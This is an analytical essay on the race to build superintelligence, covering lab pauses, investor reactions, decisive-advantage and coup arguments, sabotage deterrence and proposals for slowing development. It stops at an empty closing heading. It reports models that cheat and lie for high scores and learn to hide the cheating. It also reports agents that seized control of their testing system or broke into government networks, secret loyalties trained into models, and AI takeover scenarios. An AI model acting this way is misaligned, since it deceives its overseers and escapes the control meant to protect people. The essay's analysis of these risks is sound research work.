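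The 14-day wait probably slows research only a little. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the last, having to use the old one for the first two of those six weeks means they get about 6% less done. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will still use a new model for safety and security research during the wait, once it has judged the model safe for internal use. That should help safety work gain a little on other work, which is roughly the purpose of the wait.

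### What did restraint cost?

OpenAI argues for shared standards by claiming that its September pause hurt its competitive position. The claim needs some checking because it helps OpenAI's argument and OpenAI gives no figure for the harm.

OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it when it paused. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, days after the pause became public, and had released four Gemini 4 models by November 18. Anthropic also released new models that autumn, and China's Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. But companies plan such releases months ahead, so these would probably have come out in the same weeks without the pause. OpenAI did lose the chance to respond sooner. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that its customers waited only weeks longer.

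OpenAI's finances show no harm from its August pause in training. Its revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, which included the pause, and in November investors valued it slightly above what they had offered in September. This is only mildly reassuring, because customers pay for models that a company has already released, so any effect of stopping training would appear months later.

Anthropic's clearest loss came from holding back Mythos, a decision that Amodei thinks used up much of the company's lead of several months. Anthropic also had a weak third quarter compared with OpenAI, but for other reasons. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz points to customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps their Fable data, the poor reception of several Opus models, and the quality of Astra.

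Amodei calls the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial in a race" among companies a few months apart, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The frontier usually advances about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so six weeks amounts to about 1.7 points, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. But six weeks is also almost as long as the typical leader has stayed at the top of the index, so such a delay could easily decide who is ahead in the spring.

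Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress. Its researchers can use the time to run small experiments and clean up training data, which may make the eventual model better. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much progress Anthropic lost, because nobody will see the model it would have trained in November.

### Did investors reward Anthropic for slowing down?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay. They gained $14.57 and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* gives the same closing price. The announcement may have caused the rise, but there are several other possible explanations.

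The most important factor is Anthropic's addition to MSCI's indexes after the market closed that day, which forced some funds to buy. The share price had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day. It was up more than 3% before Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), published a few minutes before Axios first covered the essay.

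Other AI shares were rising too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Rallies 12%, Alphabet Jumps 6% as AI Rebound Rolls On* (2026) describes a general recovery that included Alphabet, which had announced no delay. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) adds that several banks had just recommended Anthropic's shares, and that bargain hunters had bought them after they fell below the offer price of $83. It also lists Amodei's safety proposals, which it says eased some investors' worries about how the company develops its models. MarketBeat, by contrast, counts the delay as bad news for the shares.

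Anthropic had already disclosed in its October filing, five weeks earlier, that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect against theft. This was very probably the same delay, so investors already knew about most of it.

Some investors may have liked Amodei's essay for reasons unrelated to restraint. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude was speeding up the work, which an investor could have read as an advertisement for Claude. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News.

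The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster. The shares kept rising after investors had had several days to consider it, and passed $123 on December 3, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. But the rise doesn't show that markets reward caution. The delay may even have lowered the price, since a 16% gain with other causes could easily hide a 5% loss.

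Anthropic could also withstand the delay better than most companies. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it had about $131 billion on hand, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. It also had unreleased models better than anything on the market. The same six weeks would hurt a developer much more if it had less money or was already behind.

Even Anthropic seems unwilling to go much further by itself. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In his reading, Anthropic is also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to improve AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with sometimes making substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, but finds it deeply disappointing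 at other times.

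## What would the winner gain, and what could everyone lose?

Developers mostly say the benefits of superintelligence would go to everyone. OpenAI says AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping people find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Amodei expects more automation to bring advances in medicine, transport and energy and to "save a lot of lives", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Common Dreams reports that other enthusiasts hope for an end to scarcity and help with climate change.

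None of these benefits requires anyone to win the race. A cancer drug works equally well whether the first or the second company to reach superintelligence designs it. The benefits are a reason to build AI, and perhaps to build it soon, but they don't explain why anyone needs to be first. The argument for being first depends on the further claim that whoever gets there first could dominate everyone else.

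### From a lead to dominance

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this claim in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. He asks when a developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals. For that to happen and change the world, four things have to be true:

1. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is fast. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or longer.
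2. The leader is further ahead than the takeoff is long. If takeoff lasts six months and the leader is nine months ahead, the leader finishes before the next developer starts. If takeoff lasts two years, the next developer starts when the leader is little more than a third of the way through.
3. The system gives its owner the means to dominate. Bostrom lists skills such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and inventing new technology, which the owner could turn into money and weapons.
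4. Whoever holds the advantage is willing to use it.

The leading companies are only a few months apart, so the leader would stay ahead through takeoff only if takeoff lasted a few months at most, or if the leader could use its own AI to extend its lead. It would also have to prevent the theft of its model. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks a company that held back a very powerful system for safety reasons could easily lose it to a leak or a theft, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Such a loss could erase a nine-month lead in a day.

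The winner might also be unwilling to use its advantage to take over the world. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it didn't use them that way. Bostrom attributes such restraint partly to human traits. People have limited ambitions and dislike gambling with what they already have, and large organisations find it hard to act as one. An AI might have none of these traits. Bostrom's last condition, willingness, is therefore most plausible if the AI itself holds the advantage, but then its developer wouldn't be the winner.

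### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which relied on people familiar with the talk. One is an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea he proposed in 2023 and still seemed to prefer. Another, which he called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, would merge the leading laboratories into something like CERN, the European physics centre.

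In the remaining ending, the "Eliezer plan", one company builds self-improving AI first, gains overwhelming economic power and "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said, adding that he had included it for completeness, as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026).

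The Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado points out that a dominant company could cut its rivals off from computing power without literally melting any chips. Altman's label is a little unfair to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2022 Yudkowsky used "burn all GPUs" as a rough example of what the first developer of a safe superintelligence might have to do to stop others from building a dangerous one. He wasn't describing how a company could corner a market, and he now wants nobody to build superintelligence.

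HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* notes that the merger would also put enormous power in one place. So two of Altman's three endings leave a single organisation in charge, and they differ mainly in whether the others agreed to it. Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind and that he had seen hardly any workable proposals for a speed limit, according to the business site Inc. Russia. Fear of the third ending gives each company a reason to keep up with the leader, which makes the leader hurry too.

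### Military and economic dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to states in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost about 300 soldiers and Iraq lost tens of thousands. The coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, none of them unimaginably advanced. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leader might even be able to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them, for example by tracking submarines with better sensors and sending swarms of tiny drones after missile launchers.

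An economic lead could have a similar effect without a war. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI makes its economy grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The country would produce half the world's output in less than five years and 90% in about 14. These growth rates are invented to show how a lasting difference in growth could matter more than any single weapon.

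The nuclear part of Aschenbrenner's case is the weakest. If a country with 600 warheads lost 98% of them in a surprise attack, it would still have 12, enough to destroy several large cities. The attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. The leading country would also have to build and deploy the sensors and drones, probably while its rival watched. Bauschard has made the same general point, that factories, energy and alliances don't improve as quickly as software does.

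The economic version also takes years, and rivals would respond. They could copy the leader's methods, buy its products or refuse to sell it raw materials. A country would therefore need to keep its lead well after it built superintelligence, and having models a few months ahead of its rivals' doesn't guarantee that.

### Power in a few hands

A winner could also use AI against people in its own country. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explains how in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay that gives his own views. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, and could lose power if enough of these people refused. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and a government can raise its revenue from data centres, refusal no longer threatens its rulers. Ball thinks people could lose their power this way even if elections continued.

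*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways AI might help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could train secret loyalties into its models, and those models might pass the loyalties on to later models they help build. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, planning and designing weapons. Within a company, secret loyalties are the most worrying of the three, because a government might buy the company's AI and put it in charge of national defence.

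A company has no army, though, and a government can shut it down. In June 2026 the US government put export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to the model, according to Inc. Russia. It is also harder to keep exclusive access to the most advanced AI when several developers are at the frontier. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could seize power on its own, but they apply much less to a president who has the company's help.

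Requiring more people to approve orders may not be enough to prevent a coup. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI army that acts only if the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs all agree. Those few people could still seize power together. He would prefer military AI that is loyal to democracy and refuses orders to overthrow it, as many human soldiers would. Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which would protect people from a would-be dictator, but only by giving the AI a veto.

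Spreading powerful AI widely would make a coup harder, but it would also give anyone who wanted to cause mass harm the means to do so. Ball opposes both wide distribution and extreme concentration, and says that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. However, he works for OpenAI, one of the companies likely to gain such control. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a hostile account of a lecture he gave in October, objects that his remedies would restrict knowledge of AI to a few companies, presumably including OpenAI.

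### Conflict before anyone wins

A country that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to stop it beforehand. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, try to turn this danger into a deterrent. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

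Under their proposal, states spy on one another's AI projects. If a state seems to be making a bid for dominance, its rivals secretly sabotage its training runs. If that fails, they can move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to bombing them. Since every state expects this response, none makes the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. (Wang now runs one of the projects that a foreign government might want to sabotage.)

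The comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful but imperfect, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after a visible attack, while deterrence by sabotage has to work before the rival succeeds. A training run that is about to start recursive self-improvement may look like any other from outside. Sabotage can also only delay a rival at best, since destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere or what its researchers know.

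False alarms are therefore a serious problem. If two countries each had a 3% chance a year of mistaking ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attacking, the chance of at least one such attack within five years would be about 26%. AI agents can raise the risk by attacking without orders. Infobae reports that agents broke into Australian government networks this way in 2026. If that happened to a Chinese military network, Beijing might reasonably take it for American sabotage.

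David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites him and the political scientist Michael Mazarr for differing views on the subject. It also argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so each side has reason to fear the other's control of them. But a war could easily destroy those factories, which gives both sides some reason for restraint.

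Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone calls it deterrence, so it is better to agree on limits in advance. They have a point, but sabotage is safer when it enforces limits that states have already agreed on than when it replaces an agreement.

### A race that no developer wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody would control the first superintelligence. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so training rewards good behaviour without determining what the system ends up wanting. In their view, a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from people's would have reasons to take resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. It would be too capable for people to stop, no matter which country's laboratory built it.

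Some of the argument depends on how far AI can surpass people. *The Problem* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and in three days became far better than any human player, without studying any human games. The result is impressive, but Go is an unusually favourable case because it has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of games against itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that any intelligent system needs observation and experiment to learn about the world. Scott Alexander replies, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that a later model will at some point surpass people. This is a good reply to doubts that models can keep improving, but experiments in biology or engineering still take time.

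Christiano reaches a less certain conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares and relies more on evidence from existing models. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers punish the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it. He says the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would, except that they didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

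Those are very large exceptions. An agent could also get the score it was aiming for and have no further use for control, and people might notice the attack in time, as Mowshowitz points out. But the agents did gain control of the system that was testing them, and it would be unwise to assume that every later swarm will have such a limited goal.

Christiano thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower because people will take precautions, and says any such number is subjective. He also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Mowshowitz agrees that there is a real danger in 2027, but warns in *AI #194* that many people have shortened their forecasts too much and should also be prepared for life to look mostly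 normal in 2029.

### Handing over control

People could also lose control by handing it to AI, without any rebellion. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company whose AI does its research, negotiates its contracts and decides where to invest. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to let the AI run it, because their competitors will do the same. Once this has happened across the economy, people no longer control it, even though nobody chose that result. Ball says the industry has a "silent consensus" that human primacy will end.

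Some people would welcome a version of this. Alexander rejects "successionism", the belief that AI should replace people or override their interests, but finds "handoverism" plausible. This is the belief that aligned AI in positions of power might serve people's interests better than human rulers do. He says that a state is a kind of service provider, and that if AI legislators could keep order and share out wealth better than politicians, people should let them.

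Teslo (2026) objects in *Handing over humanity* that it's unclear how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, or how most of humanity would consent to its rule. Alexander's argument assumes a trustworthy AI, so it offers little help to people deciding whether to trust a particular one. His analogy also leaves out whether people could reverse their decision. Voters can replace a bad government, and a city can dismiss its rubbish collectors, but people might never be able to remove a superintelligence they had put in charge of the army.

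The dispute became a quarrel between companies on November 25, 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions and reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide had described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that the argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Axios stood by its report.

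Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it drive a car or design a drug. He has mixed views on automating tasks, and says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't address Ball's example, in which people automate one useful task after another until there's little left for them to decide.

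Altman calls a gradual handover a "terrible idea", but OpenAI faces the same pressures and has made automated research its first goal. Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He is largely right about the products, though OpenAI has proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. According to Business Today, Altman said that preventing a handover would require companies to deal with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic has chosen handover as its plan, because he thinks it has no plan.

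### Do the reasons to race defeat themselves?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should refuse to race. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, three dangers follow:

- China would have a reason to attack before the United States could win, and the reverse.
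- AI powerful enough to defeat a rival state might also be powerful enough to escape its owner, and a race leaves less time to prevent that.
- The few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

The argument works well against someone who thinks superintelligence will be powerful enough to defeat China but expects no trouble controlling it. It doesn't prove that racing is always irrational, because the same assumptions also make losing worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States puts its own risk of losing control at 10% and the chance that China builds superintelligence at 20%, and considers the two equally bad. On those numbers alone, it would build. Adding a 5% chance that racing causes a catastrophic war and a 5% chance that someone uses the system to seize power at home brings the chance of at least one disaster to about 19%,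 if the three risks are independent. That is still slightly below 20%, so the United States would still build.

Small changes in these assumptions reverse the answer. If the risk of war were 10%, the total would be about 23%, and holding back would be better. It would also be better if American leaders thought a Chinese superintelligence was only half as bad as those disasters, since the 20% chance would then count as 10%. A government that wants to race therefore has to believe both that losing would be nearly as bad as catastrophe and that its own project is fairly safe, but few people who call for a race defend both claims.

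Pursuing military power through AI also wouldn't necessarily lead to loss of control, since specialised systems with no aims of their own might be enough for a military advantage. But the developers say they want general superintelligence, and this objection only supports building specialised systems. In Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), Ball asks why he should envy another country for being quicker to build machines that it can't control either.

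### What if there is no finish line?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a winner's prize. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to use them. The later stages are slow, because businesses have to reorganise their work and hospitals or banks can't take many risks. Factories needed decades to make good use of electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, with no threshold at which its effects suddenly arrive. They also doubt that powerful AI can stay in a few hands for long, since knowledge spreads and a given model gets cheaper to build.

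If they are right, a developer that reaches some level of ability six months early gains six months of extra sales. Nobody would get a decisive advantage, so the prize and the special dangers *The Manhattan Trap* describes would mostly disappear.

Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. The leader on Epoch's index kept changing, and Chinese developers stayed within about a year of the frontier despite having far fewer chips. Mowshowitz reports that shopping by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, but from such a low base that it was still too small to affect the wider economy.

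But slow adoption limits AI research much less, because a laboratory can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without persuading a hospital or retraining a workforce. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace is therefore the hardest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. A doubling is still far from the sudden takeoff in Bostrom's argument, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that experiments need chips and time, and that rivals are speeding up too.

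Cybersecurity is also awkward for them. Ball describes a wave of disclosures in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", after frontier models found serious flaws in some of the internet's core software. Defenders can use the same models to repair those flaws, but someone has to install each repair, while attackers don't have to wait for anyone to adopt anything.

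## How could the race be slowed or stopped?

One company can't slow the race unless its rivals slow down too. Any serious proposal therefore has to specify who must agree, what they would limit, how others would check, and what would happen to a party that refused. Most proposals are weakest on the last point.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What it limits | How others check | If a party refuses |
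|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company (Amodei's first step) | Each company, by itself | Nothing directly | The evaluators have access like an employee's | Embarrassment, unless the law requires it |
| Shared limits among democracies (Amodei's second step) | Leading companies and their governments | Capability, compute, or AI's use in AI research | The same evaluators | Not settled |
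| Five principles for a US law (Amodei) | Congress and the president | Unsafe models, and how soon a new model may help build another | Licensed testers and evaluators | Regulators block training, use or release |
| Capability thresholds (OpenAI) | Frontier developers | Progress without enough safeguards | Perplexity and other tests | Not stated |
| White House Accord | Companies that sign | Nothing directly | An outside auditor | No legal penalty |
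| Inspectorate like the nuclear agency | The main AI powers | Large projects that fail common standards | Records and inspections | Other states impose penalties |
| Joint laboratory like CERN | Governments or leading companies | Rival projects, if members close them | Members work in the same place | Outsiders keep competing |
| Draft treaty banning superintelligence | The United States and China first | Large training runs and some research | Chip registers and inspections | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |

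### What Amodei proposes

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September 12 he had changed his mind and proposed three steps.

The first is for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A company can do this without anyone's permission, and Anthropic has already started. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but without them, rivals would have to take a company's word that it had slowed down.

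The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, once a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified alignment checks before going further. Companies could also restrict training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

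The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, while keeping their export controls on chips.

In November Amodei added five principles for an American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it and when they began using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
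2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. Safety requirements would rise with capability. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

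Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute, but he proposes no values for them and would leave a qualified agency to set them, which postpones the hardest decision. Under the principles, though, a regulator could stop a company that refused to cooperate.

In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under Anthropic's framework from that month, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and face civil penalties for false statements. Anthropic also wanted a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't shop around for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

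### How the 60- to 90-day wait would work

The wait limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. Suppose AI became so good at research that it could design and train its successor almost instantly. Without a wait, only a shortage of chips would limit the number of rounds of improvement in a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six rounds, and a 90-day wait about four. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out voluntarily would allow 26.

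Training currently takes time, so the effect would be smaller. If a company needs six weeks to build each model and always uses the latest one, it can complete almost nine rounds a year. Adding 60 to 90 days to each round would leave three or four, and adding 14 days would leave six or seven. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so progress would slow by less than the number of rounds.

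People would use the time to study the new model before it influenced the next one. Regulators could extend the wait, and the company could use the model for safety work in the meantime. Amodei wants to prevent only full self-improvement, in which no human takes part, and doesn't object to researchers using AI as a tool.

A regulator would find this wait hard to apply. It limits how often a model can help build a better one, but not how much better each new model is. Since it applies only to models that are much more capable than before, a developer could avoid it by training a series of slightly better ones. The exception for safety work is also hard to police, because a better method that a model finds for training honest assistants may also help train more capable ones. An evaluator would need records of who used the new model, for what, and where the results went.

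### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

OpenAI wants "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

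Unlike a fixed pause, this would give companies a reason to do the safety work instead of waiting for a date to pass, because a developer could continue once it solved the safety problem.

The difficulty is deciding when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Companies' scores aren't directly comparable, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model averages a log-perplexity of 0.70 on tokens four characters long, and another averages 0.80 on tokens five characters long. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks worse, but it predicts the text better because its score per character is 0.16, compared with 0.175 for the first.

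Scoring by character solves that problem, and a neutral body could keep the test text secret so that no developer could train on it. But perplexity would still leave out improvements made after pretraining, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build something much more dangerous. The "other tests" would have to catch this, and they would probably end up mattering more than perplexity.

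OpenAI doesn't say who would judge the tests or what would happen to a developer that ignored them. Its June proposal for national rules had a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure capability, where to set thresholds and who would assess it.

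Demis Hassabis would give this kind of job to a standards body covering all the leading developers. It could choose the tests and update them faster than a legislature could. But it would need the backing of a government or its members to make a developer comply. If developers could leave at will, the body would be weakest when one of them thought it was about to win the race.

### The employees' letter

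Employees of the frontier companies have also called for a slowdown in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive associates the letter with slowing AI progress so that alignment research, and perhaps the wider economy, can catch up. In his September essay, Amodei uses the letter's phrase for his own goal and links to the letter.

The letter can't bind any company, but its signatories have some influence because frontier developers depend on a small number of skilled people who could easily find work elsewhere. Signatories can also report what they see, which makes it harder for a company to pretend it has slowed down. But an employee who leaves in protest gives up both kinds of influence, and the company may replace them with someone less worried.

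### Why competitors can't simply agree

Competitors that agree to limit their output usually break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, without considering the reasons for them.

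*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could fall into the second group because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Even if a court did weigh the reasons for a pause, safety might not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

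The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead considers several versions:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there's little legal risk, but nobody can count on the others.
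- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the companies have a better defence. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work, though.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, they run the greatest risk.

The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also what a prosecutor would use to prove that competitors had made an agreement. Holland & Knight adds that wording matters, since companies that agree to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable are much safer legally than companies that agree to slow down together.

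Well before Amodei's essay, AI companies worried that working together would attract regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this concern inside the laboratories and notes that Anthropic had already asked for official guidance. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

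Antitrust officials were skeptical of an exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and suggested that existing law was enough. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share information about cyber threats, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which he said OpenAI had been doing for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

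They are probably right about talking, because warning a rival about a flaw is much like sharing a computer-virus alert. But the 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements on when to train or release a model, which are quite different. New guidance wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses.

Congress could remove most of the obstacle by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers who stop to comply with a law aren't conspiring. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's fifth principle to his second step.

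### An inspectorate or a joint laboratory

American law can't slow a Chinese developer directly, so some people want an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested one in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. The inspectorate would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and could restrict what the developer did with its system. They also suggested that governments might agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, which is close to what Amodei proposed three years later.

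Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the records with what they find and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency can't punish anyone, but it can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness, and both the United States and China hold vetoes.

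The analogy is also imperfect because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied, and a stolen copy fits on a few hard drives. Inspectors would have to count chips rather than models, since chips are physical and hard to make.

A joint laboratory would give all its members the same results, which would remove their reason to race each other. The model is CERN, which twelve European countries founded in the 1950s to do physics that none could afford alone. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), goes furthest, proposing that the joint laboratory be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI and that its members ban such work everywhere else.

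Without that ban, a joint laboratory would be one more competitor, though a very strong one. The ban would give it the concentrated power that Altman's critics worry about. Hassabis said in early 2025 that he would pair a CERN for AGI with an inspectorate to deal with unsafe projects and a body like the United Nations to decide how people used the results. That would divide the power but require agreement on three new institutions instead of one.

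### A prohibition

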